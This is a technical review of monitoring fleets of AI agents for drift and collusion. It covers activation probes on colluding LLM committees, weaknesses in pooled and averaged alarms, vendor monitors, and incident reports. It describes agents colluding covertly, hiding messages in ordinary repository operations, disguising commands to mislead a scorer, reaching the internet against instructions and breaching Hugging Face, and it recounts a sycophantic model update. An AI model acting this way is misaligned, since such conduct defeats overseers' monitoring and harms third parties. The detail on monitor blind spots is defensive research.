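- The proofs assume that the distribution of in-control readings never changes. But the simulated agents learn, and their readings drift even without a fault. If this assumption held, the operator could simply use a fixed baseline.
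- The proof about slow change assumes a particular pattern of change over time, which the simulated changes do not follow.

Helm and colleagues acknowledge that readings are not independent and identically distributed, either in practice or in their simulations, but they expect the results to extend to some kinds of dependent data. They also assume, rather than derive, a relationship between how many answers change and how far the fleet moves on the map. The simulations therefore illustrate the trade-off but do not confirm the theorem.

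The trade-off is less severe when the operator knows which behaviour should stay the same. Eight of the ten questions in the five-agent system had permanent answers, and agents that learned normally answered them almost perfectly. An operator could check accuracy on those eight questions against a fixed limit without penalising the agents for learning new answers to the other two. This works only for behaviour with a known correct standard, and much of what deployed agents do has no such standard.

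## Experiments: alarms for groups that may be colluding

Collusion changes several agents at once, and an operator doesn't know beforehand which agents take part or how many. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) compared a per-agent rule with group statistics on language-model agents, with every rule held to the same false-alarm rate. Bridgeford and Helm's experiment lacks this comparison. But colluding agents change a great deal, so Mohsin and Rahman's results are weaker evidence about slight drift.

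### The committees and their look-alikes

In each simulated episode, a committee of three to eight agents discusses a case for four rounds and then votes between two options, only one of which the evidence supports. In some episodes, one or more agents are privately instructed to steer the committee towards the other option, called the target, without anyone noticing. When two or more agents receive this instruction, they can also message each other privately. The monitor has access to every agent's public messages and internal activations, but not to the instructions or the private messages.

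All the agents run on one model, Qwen3-14B. The 50 scenarios come from NARCBench, a benchmark that Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. Mohsin and Rahman report 2,500 committee episodes, although their main comparison alone uses 2,900: 1,000 attempts at collusion, of which 412 succeeded, and 1,900 episodes without collusion. In a second task, with 1,476 episodes, a review board decides whether to merge a flawed code change.

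Only 700 of those 1,900 are ordinary committees. The rest resemble collusion in some way:

- In 600, some agents confer privately for an honest reason.
- In 300, some agents receive the collusion instruction with a note saying that they have decided against it, and they refuse in private.
- In 150, some agents openly admit to preferring the target.
- In 150, the chair publicly favours the target because of its cost.

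The main comparison scores each episode before the vote. At that point, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the target detects nothing, but after the vote it separates successful collusion from honest episodes almost perfectly.

### From activations to one alarm

Mohsin and Rahman record each agent's activations at three middle layers of the model as the agent finishes a public message. They train a probe on messages from colluders and from all the honest groups, including the look-alikes. For each layer, the probe finds the direction that best separates the colluders' messages from the honest groups' messages. An agent's score is how far its activations lie along these directions, averaged over the layers and standardised against messages from agents that are not colluding.

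Four rules turn the agents' scores into one risk value for the group:

- The first takes the highest single score, which amounts to applying the same limit to every agent.
- The fixed-pair rule, from NARCBench, assumes that exactly two agents collude.
- The average scan compares the average score of each possible group of suspects with the average of the other agents.
- The likelihood scan adds up the log-likelihood ratios of all the agents whose scores look more like a colluder's than an honest agent's.

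For k suspects among n agents, the average scan computes

S = (average of the suspects − average of the others) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k))

and keeps the highest value. If five agents score 4, 3, 1, 0 and −1, the best group is the first two, with S = 3.8. Adding the same amount to all five scores leaves S unchanged, so this scan can't detect a shift that the whole fleet shares. The likelihood scan can, because it compares each agent with a fixed standard.

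### Detection at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate

The table shows how many of the 1,000 attempts each rule detected before the vote, when 1 per cent of the 1,900 other episodes raised an alarm.

| Rule | Attempts detected (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | 86 | 82–89 |
| Likelihood scan | 85 | 81–89 |
| Average scan | 76 | 70–84 |

Pooling therefore added nothing to detection here, probably mainly because each colluder's signal was so large. In related episodes where agents could choose whether to collude, those that did had an average score of 4.92. If scores were independent and normal, a limit of 2.88 on each agent would give a committee of five a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Two agents with scores centred on 4.92 would then trigger the alarm more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The actual detection rate is lower, at least partly because the look-alikes raise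 the threshold.

Pooling would matter more if the shifts were small. If four of the five agents shifted by one standard deviation, the highest score would detect the change in about 12 per cent of checks and the pooled statistic Z in about 30 per cent. The small size of the committees also limits the benefit of pooling. Pooling seven agents multiplies a common shift by at most √7, or about 2.6, compared with ten for a fleet of 100.

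Pooling data across agents is still essential when agents begin to move together while each one looks normal. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers bidding agents that coordinate while each agent's bid distribution stays competitive. Any test that compares one agent's distribution with a competitive benchmark then has power exactly equal to its false-alarm rate.

The 1 per cent false-alarm rate in Mohsin and Rahman's comparison is an average over a particular mix of episodes, and it allows 19 false alarms among the 1,900. About 15 of the 19 came from the 300 episodes in which agents refused the instruction, where the alarm fired about 5 per cent of the time. The rate in the other 1,600 was only about 0.25 per cent. An operator whose agents often receive and refuse such instructions would therefore get far more false alarms than one whose agents rarely do.

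With a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.1 per cent, the highest single score still detected 70 per cent of attempts. That limit allows only four false alarms even in a larger set of 3,894 episodes, so the true rate is uncertain.

### Naming the group

The scans are more useful for identifying the colluders. Mohsin and Rahman measure this with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of agents that are both suspects and colluders, divided by the number that are either. The average scan scored 1.00, so it selected exactly the right agents, without being given their number. The likelihood scan scored 0.92, and a classifier that used only the agents' messages scored 0.56. The highest-score rule selects only one agent, so its overlap can't exceed 0.25 when four agents collude.

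The fixed-pair rule worked best when two agents colluded but failed for larger groups. The highest score and the likelihood scan each detected 82 to 95 per cent of attempts for every group size from two to seven. An operator could use either to raise the alarm and the average scan to list the suspects.

### A shared instruction looks like a shared intention

These results depend on what the probe's score measures. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by comparing colluders with agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluder scores higher than a randomly chosen refuser. It is 1 if the scores separate the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if they do no better than chance.

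The probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, but it could have relied on the note in the refusers' prompts saying that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman rescored the same public messages without the instruction, the note or the private messages in the context, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In repetitions with the code-review task and two other models, it fell from almost 1 to between 0.75 and 0.80. Most of the original separation therefore came from the text the agents had received.

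Removing text also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could weaken its performance. To check this, they trained a second probe on agents that all had the same instruction and chose freely whether to join. It still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the text was removed, so the activations contain some information about the agent's decision. However, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the best version of this probe detected only 45 per cent of attempts.

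The timing of the alarms also suggests that the first probe mainly detects the instruction. When the monitor ran during the discussion, it detected 93 per cent of attempts, usually in the round in which the instruction arrived. The alarm fired in 59 per cent of episodes in which the instructed agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90 per cent of episodes in which they did act.

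Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt a published detector, AcMAS, that works much like a drift monitor. It measures how far an agent's activations are from the average of 100 normal messages. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders, 85 per cent of refusers, 76 per cent of agents that conferred honestly and 19 per cent of ordinary agents. Most of these agents had received an unusual instruction, so a drift alarm would be justified, but it would be a mistake to infer collusion from it.

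Researchers have found the same problem in single agents. In *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a probe scored an AUROC of 0.998 at detecting attacks on a computer-use agent, but the test labels recorded only whether an injected input was present, not how the agent responded. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing text that revealed a behaviour, such as system prompts, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

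One edited prompt or shared document could raise many agents' scores at once, which would trigger a fleet-level alarm whether or not the agents acted on that input. To show that the agents had a common aim, the operator would need to compare them with agents that received the same input and did not act on it.

The probe responds to more than the wording of an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents to pursue the target without any instruction in the prompt, and the probe distinguished them from honestly trained agents with an AUROC of 0.995. Their suggested interpretation is that the probe detects a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, whatever the goal's source. But the fine-tuning used colluders' replies, so the probe may have detected some other trace of those replies.

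A probe that detects instructed collusion may also fail to detect collusion that arises without instruction. On another research group's episodes, in which agents colluded openly without being told to, the probe performed at chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89.

### When the prompts change

Each instruction in the benchmark has five wordings, and Mohsin and Rahman always tested the probe on a wording that was not used to train it. They set the threshold by conformal calibration, which requires new honest episodes to resemble those used for calibration. With the usual calibration, the false-alarm rate exceeded its target under a new wording, because honest agents with a private instruction scored higher than expected. The size of this failure is unclear, because Mohsin and Rahman do not say by how much the rate exceeded its target, and they also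 report an actual rate of 0.8 per cent, within the 1 per cent budget, for the alarm that ran during the discussion.

Calibrating on honest episodes whose wording was not in the probe's training data solved the problem. The actual rate was then 1.0 per cent for a target of 1 per cent and 5.6 per cent for a target of 5 per cent, and the alarm still detected 86 per cent of attempts.

The table shows the actual false-alarm rates they reported for larger changes when they kept a threshold meant to give 1 per cent.

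| Change after calibration | Actual false-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|
| From one task to the other (both directions) | 2.5 and 4.0 |
| To honestly fine-tuned agents with no private instruction | 21 |
| To agents on the original model with no private instruction | 28 |

When the task changed, the AUROC stayed at 0.97 or higher because the probe still ranked colluders above honest agents. But all the scores had moved relative to the threshold, so an alarm can exceed its budget even when the AUROC is high.

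A threshold can also become too insensitive. In the experiment on agents under pressure to reveal a secret, Raghav's threshold caught most of the leaking calls in the development conversations but only about half in the later test conversations.

An operator who sets a threshold on earlier traffic faces the same risk after any change to the prompts. Pooling increases the risk, because a rewording can shift every agent's score in the same direction. Suppose Z and per-agent thresholds are both set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per check, and a harmless edit raises the scores of 100 independent agents by 0.2 standard deviations. The false-alarm rate then rises to about 14 per cent for Z, but only to about 0.25 per cent for per-agent thresholds.

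The operator can recalibrate after each edit using only honest traffic, with no examples of collusion. Calibrating on several rewordings in advance would avoid the wait for new data, but the number of wordings would then matter as well as the number of episodes. If the next wording is no more unusual than the earlier ones, it has an even chance of raising scores more than a single calibration wording did. With 19 calibration wordings, it has a 5 per cent chance of raising scores more than all of them did.

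### Sequential tests for collusion

Other work in 2026 proposes ways to accumulate evidence of collusion over time, but does less to test the false-alarm rate on language-model agents. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) look for concepts that two agents' activations share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. On committees of four, the average AUROC across four models rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. They call the method a sequential detector, but they do not test a running alarm with a limit on false alarms over the whole discussion. They use a 5 per cent false-positive rate only to select the episodes in which they check whether the method identifies the right agents.

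The method also assumes that honest agents have the same role. When roles differed, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, since honest agents with related roles can also share concepts. The honest committees had not received the collusion instruction, so the results don't show whether the method detected a shared instruction or a shared decision.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) does limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Its test is for repeated games, and it bets that some agent could have gained by choosing a different action. Firms that jointly keep prices high, for example, may each be giving up profit they could make by undercutting the others. The test keeps a separate wealth for each action of each agent, starting at 1, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches the total number of actions divided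 by α, the permitted probability of a false alarm. For two agents with two actions each and α = 0.01, that threshold is 400. Gauthier and colleagues mention collusion as a possible use, but their experiments use simulated games, not language models. The test also requires knowing what each agent would have earned from the actions it did not take.

Rose and colleagues describe a more general method that could use any of the group scores above. It converts the p-value p from each round into a bet, for example 1/(2√p), and multiplies the bets. The alarm fires when the product reaches 1/α, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α. Three rounds with p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, enough for an alarm at α = 0.01. A single round would need a p-value of 0.000025 to trigger the same alarm. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests to future work. The limit on false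 alarms holds only if the p-values are valid in every round, and a reworded prompt could make them too small.

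## Observation: monitoring products and incidents in deployed fleets

Several vendors offer monitors for fleets of agents, and developers have published accounts of failures that affected many copies of a model at once. These sources are less controlled than experiments, but a monitor's documentation is detailed enough to work out what its alarms can detect, and incident reports show which measurements people were watching when the failures happened.

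### The averaged profile in Nomotic's fleet monitor

Nomotic is an open-source tool that approves or blocks agents' actions as they happen. It also keeps a profile of each agent's normal behaviour, covering the kinds of action the agent takes, the targets it acts on, when and how fast it works, how often the tool approves its requests, and which actions it takes in response to particular instruction words. By default, Nomotic's *Behavioral Fingerprints* sets a 100-action warm-up for each agent's baseline. The tool then compares the agent's latest 100 actions with that baseline.

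The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2,

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Its scale is not intuitive, so the table gives some worked values. In the first three rows, the agent's other actions keep their relative proportions.

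| Change in an agent's actions | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Reads fall from 80 to 77 per cent | 0.001 |
| Reads fall from 80 to 60 per cent | 0.035 |
| Reads fall from 90 to 50 per cent | 0.15 |
| Reads fall from 70 to 50 per cent, queries from 30 to 20, and writes rise from 0 to 30 | 0.17 |

The tool averages all the agents' distributions and measures the divergence between this average and a fleet baseline, with a default limit of 0.15. In Nomotic's example, a fleet has 50 agents, each with its own limit of 0.20. If 40 of them drift by 0.15, no individual alarm fires, but the fleet alarm is supposed to catch the change.

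With the default limit, it would not. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is convex, which means that the divergence between two averages is never greater than the average of the individual divergences. If the other ten agents stay the same, that average is (40 × 0.15)/50 = 0.12, so the fleet profile can't move by more than 0.12. It will usually move less. Suppose every agent normally spends 90 per cent of its actions reading, and 40 of them fall to 50 per cent. The fleet's share falls to 58 per cent, a divergence of about 0.10. (Some software reports the square root of the divergence. The upper bound is then 0.134, which is still below the limit.)

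If ten agents stay the same, the other 40 would each have to drift by at least 0.1875, just below their individual limit, for the fleet alarm to fire. If some agents drift towards writing and others away from it, the changes partly cancel in the average, as they do in the pooled statistic Z. The bound applies to any score that is purely a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which excludes the timing score because 40 per cent of it measures the change in how often the agent acts.

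### Where the limits should be

Because of convexity, a fleet limit must be well below the individual limit to catch much that the individual limit misses. It can be lower without causing more false alarms because the fleet average is much less noisy. Suppose an agent's actions are independent, 80 per cent of them are reads, and its baseline is known exactly. A limit of about 0.02 on its latest 100 actions would then give roughly one false alarm in 1,000 checks and detect a fall in reads to 60 per cent in about 87 per cent of checks. When 50 such agents are averaged, the noise in the divergence is 50 times smaller, so the limit can be about 0.0004. The fleet alarm would then detect a fall across all the agents from 80 to a little over 77 per cent with about the same reliability.

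The limits in the example are much less sensitive. An agent that normally reads 80 per cent of the time would not reach a divergence of 0.20 until its share of reads fell to about 29 per cent. Nomotic also gives an example of fleet drift, in which a fleet of 200 agents goes from 80 to 60 per cent "read-heavy". If those figures are shares of actions, the divergence is 0.035. That is less than a quarter of the default fleet limit, and on the tool's own severity scale any score below 0.05 means no meaningful drift.

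Real actions are not independent, and an agent with hundreds of possible targets has a noisier profile than one with two kinds of action. Limits as low as 0.02 and 0.0004 could therefore cause many false alarms. An operator would have to set each limit from quiet logs and check it on uncorrelated noise. Neither the documentation nor the project's README gives a false-alarm rate for the defaults.

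The fleet baseline also moves, because each update keeps 90 per cent of the old baseline and adds 10 per cent of the new profile. By default, the tool recalculates fleet drift every 50 observations. If it updated the baseline each time, less than half of the original would remain after seven checks. In a fleet of 50, that is about seven actions per agent. Even a sudden change could then disappear from the score within a day.

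### Clustering the agents that drift

A separate alarm checks for agents that drift "in the same direction". The tool represents each agent that has recently drifted as a vector of its five drift scores, then calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors. By default, the alarm fires when at least three agents drift within 300 seconds of one another and have similarities above 0.7.

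The five scores are divergences or similar measures between 0 and 1. None can be negative, so the vector shows how much each part of the agent's behaviour changed but not in which direction. An agent whose reads fall from 80 to 60 per cent has the same action score as one whose reads rise from 60 to 80, because the divergence is symmetric. If nothing else changes, the similarity between the two agents is 1, although they have moved in opposite directions.

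Second, unrelated agents often look similar. If the entries of both vectors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected product of two entries is 1/4 and the expected square of one is 1/3, so a typical similarity is about 0.75. Roughly 70 per cent of such pairs exceed the limit of 0.7. If ten agents drifted independently in the same five minutes, some group of three would almost certainly qualify. If the entries could be negative and the vectors pointed in random directions, only about 6 per cent of pairs would exceed 0.7. Real scores are unlikely to be uniform, but any measure that is never negative will raise the similarities.

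The operator could avoid both problems by dividing each signed change, such as the rise or fall in the share of each kind of action, by its usual variation and then comparing the results. The time window also matters, because an agent that takes 20 actions an hour needs five hours to fill a window of 100 actions. Agents affected by the same update could therefore register drift hours apart and never enter the same cluster.

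A false cluster can also affect what the operator does next. If the tool's policy optimiser is on when this alarm fires, it compares fixing a shared cause with intervening on each agent separately, according to Nomotic's *Fleet Behavioral Monitoring*. An alarm from the averaged profile does not trigger this comparison.

### Amazon's coordination baselines

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* focuses on traffic between agents. It advises customers to record how often agents message each other, how often each workflow runs, how long agents take to respond and how many errors occur between each pair of agents. Customers then collect baselines during normal operation and use Amazon's anomaly-detection service to detect departures from them. The guidance also recommends mapping which agents communicate and alerting on any unexpected connection, so a single message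 between two agents that should never communicate is enough to trigger an alarm, without a statistical threshold.

These metrics could reveal agents that start to interact in new ways, which an average of their individual profiles might miss. But the number of streams grows quickly with the size of the fleet. If all 1,225 pairs in a fleet of 50 communicated and the operator checked each pair's error rate hourly against limits of three standard deviations, normally distributed noise alone would cause more than three false alarms an hour on average. The guidance warns that poor baselines lead to too many false alarms or to missed problems, but it gives no target false-alarm rate and no method for dividing one among the metrics.

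AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends building each agent's baseline from two to four weeks of data. With four weeks of data, the lowest false-alarm rate the conformal rule can guarantee is 1 in 29 per day for daily readings or 1 in 673 per hour for hourly readings, which is about one false alarm every four weeks in either case. Guaranteeing a lower rate requires either more history or an assumption about the shape of the distribution. AWS also recommends rolling updates to the baselines, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or longer for stable ones, so slow drift can become part of the baseline.

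### A withdrawn update and a partial fault

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The update resembled a change to a fleet of agents because it altered many copies at once, although these copies were chatting with users rather than taking actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* observes that a single default cannot suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

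Before the release, OpenAI had both aggregate test results and the impressions of individuals who had tried the model informally. OpenAI later reported that its offline evaluations, which test a model's answers before release, generally looked good. An A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users, also seemed favourable. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) concludes that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust these results over the informal testers' impressions.

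The A/B test was a fleet-level comparison with a control group, the design that best separates the effects of an update from those of other causes. It was still a poor test of whether the update was safe, because it measured user approval, which does not distinguish a better reply from a more flattering one. OpenAI believes that new training signals based on users' ratings had weakened the signal that was keeping sycophancy in check.

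A direct measure of flattery would probably not have needed much statistical sensitivity. Suppose a second model classifies replies, and the share it labels as flattering rises from 20 to 21 per cent. With a false-alarm probability of 0.001, comparing about 62,000 replies from each version would detect the rise 90 per cent of the time. A service with hundreds of millions of users produces far more. But the operator must first think to measure flattery, and the classifier must be able to recognise it.

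Faults in the infrastructure behind a model may affect only some requests, so they may barely change the average quality of replies. Anthropic described three infrastructure faults in a September 2025 postmortem. Suppose 1 per cent of requests go to misconfigured servers, and the quality score of those replies falls by one standard deviation. The average over all requests falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, so detecting the drop in 90 per cent of checks takes about 191,000 scored replies. If the operator divides the requests among 100 equal groups of servers, and one group contains the fault, 31 replies from each group are enough, or 3,100 in total. To do this, the operator needs to record which server handled each request.

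### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure of a fleet of agents happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its models, including an internal research model, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Many of the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, began to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

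METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the agents' activity between 7 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in a shared software repository. About 700 joined the attack.

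OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, lists several occasions before and after the attack when staff or monitoring systems detected something wrong.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent in a training run using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team observed the activity |
| 27 June | Unusual network scanning | Responders found that agents were using the repository as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
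| 5 July | A repository outage after heavy agent activity | Responders took the repository offline and restricted access, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Security tools raised the alerts on 27 June and 19 July, and the one on 5 July followed a service failure. All three alerts responded to side effects of the agents' activity. OpenAI states that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have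 led to a faster response.

### What a fleet statistic could have added

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, so the normal number of messages between them was zero. Within a few hours of the first message on the evening of 8 July, more than 50 agents had posted over 1,000 messages on the main board. Any monitor that counted these messages would have exceeded its alert limit that night, more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. But the messages were hard to recognise because the agents hid them in ordinary-looking repository operations.

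Per-agent monitoring could also have worked. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. At the time, the company used such monitoring mainly for internal coding work and had not extended it to all research. This is the developer's own estimate, made in hindsight, and the report doesn't include how many false alarms the monitor would raise on normal runs. Still, the incident shows that a monitor has to cover the right activity and that someone has to act on the alarm, but it doesn't show that pooling small signals was necessary.

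An averaged profile might have missed even this change. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board made up at most 6 per cent of them. By the convexity bound, the fleet's average profile could then have moved by no more than 0.06, well below a limit of 0.15, even if all 1,200 had behaved in a completely new way and the others had stayed the same. A higher criticism statistic or a count of agents with unusual scores would suit this pattern much better. Each agent worked on a single evaluation task, so its baseline would have to come from earlier runs of similar tasks.

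Grouping the agents by task would also have helped. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. An operator who knew which tasks were unsolved could have monitored the agents working on them as a separate group.

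The investigation also found slower changes, closer to the drift that fleet statistics are designed to detect. OpenAI used AI-assisted reviews to examine millions of past training and evaluation runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also became more frequent. A monitor that counted all unauthorised messages equally would have shown little change, so an operator should track serious cases separately.

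These trends developed as training changed the model, and every agent running on a later version would have had the same change. They are the clearest public example of drift shared by many agents, but OpenAI found them after the incident. Its report gives no baseline or alarm limit for them, so we can't tell how early a calibrated monitor would have detected them.

The logs had weaknesses. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. The agents were trying to mislead the automated scorer, but a fleet monitor that relied on the same transcripts would also have received false data. METR also notes that its datasets lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that it had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An operator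 can reduce the risk of false data by taking some measurements, such as network traffic, from systems that the agents can't alter.

### Fleets spread over many organisations

OpenAI controlled all the agents in its evaluation, yet it needed another organisation's records to understand what they had done. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Three days later, OpenAI investigated unusual activity in its own systems, initially with no sign that it was related to the intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the two when it found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

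Most agents will be harder to observe as a group. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. They argue that some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. Detection has the same limit, because each organisation usually has logs only for its own agents.

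A model's developer can compare requests from many customers, as Anthropic did when it tracked the length of turns in Claude Code across users. It also knows when it changed the model. But it may not know what happened after an agent called a customer's private tool, and it can't observe copies that customers run on their own computers. A cloud provider may have records of the traffic between agents without knowing what each agent was supposed to do.

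Mei's rule lets organisations share summaries instead of logs, which could help them detect some of the drift that each would miss alone. Suppose 100 organisations each run ten agents on the same model, and an update raises every agent's mean by 0.2 standard deviations. With a false-alarm probability of 0.001, each organisation has a 0.7 per cent chance of detecting the change in one check of its own Z. If all of them sent their Z values to a trusted third party, it could combine them and detect the shift more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

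This calculation assumes independent agents. Across 1,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.0015 between agents in normal operation would raise the false-alarm rate of the combined statistic from 0.1 to about 2.5 per cent, unless the third party allowed for it. The organisations would also have to measure the same behaviour over the same hours. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for agents' logs that records which model and tools an agent used and what data it accessed, and has built-in privacy protections. The shared format would make the scores easier to compare.

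They also suggest that companies record less about low-risk agents, citing the network security practice of logging perhaps one packet in 1,000. Such sampling can be acceptable for detecting a shift common to the whole fleet. If a fleet takes a million independent actions a day, a sample of 1,000 can still detect a common shift of about 0.14 standard deviations in 90 per cent of checks. Drift in a handful of agents is much easier to miss, because the sample may contain only a few of their actions.

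Outside researchers depend on the developer for access. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Searching the training data matters most for drift because it could show how often a behaviour occurred before anyone noticed it.

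None of the developers or vendors discussed here has published a direct comparison of fleet-level and per-agent alarms on a deployed fleet. Such a comparison would need each agent's scores over several months, the dates of all model and prompt updates, and the alarms each method raised at the same false-alarm rate. The months when nothing changed would also show how strongly deployed agents' scores are normally correlated, which has not been published.
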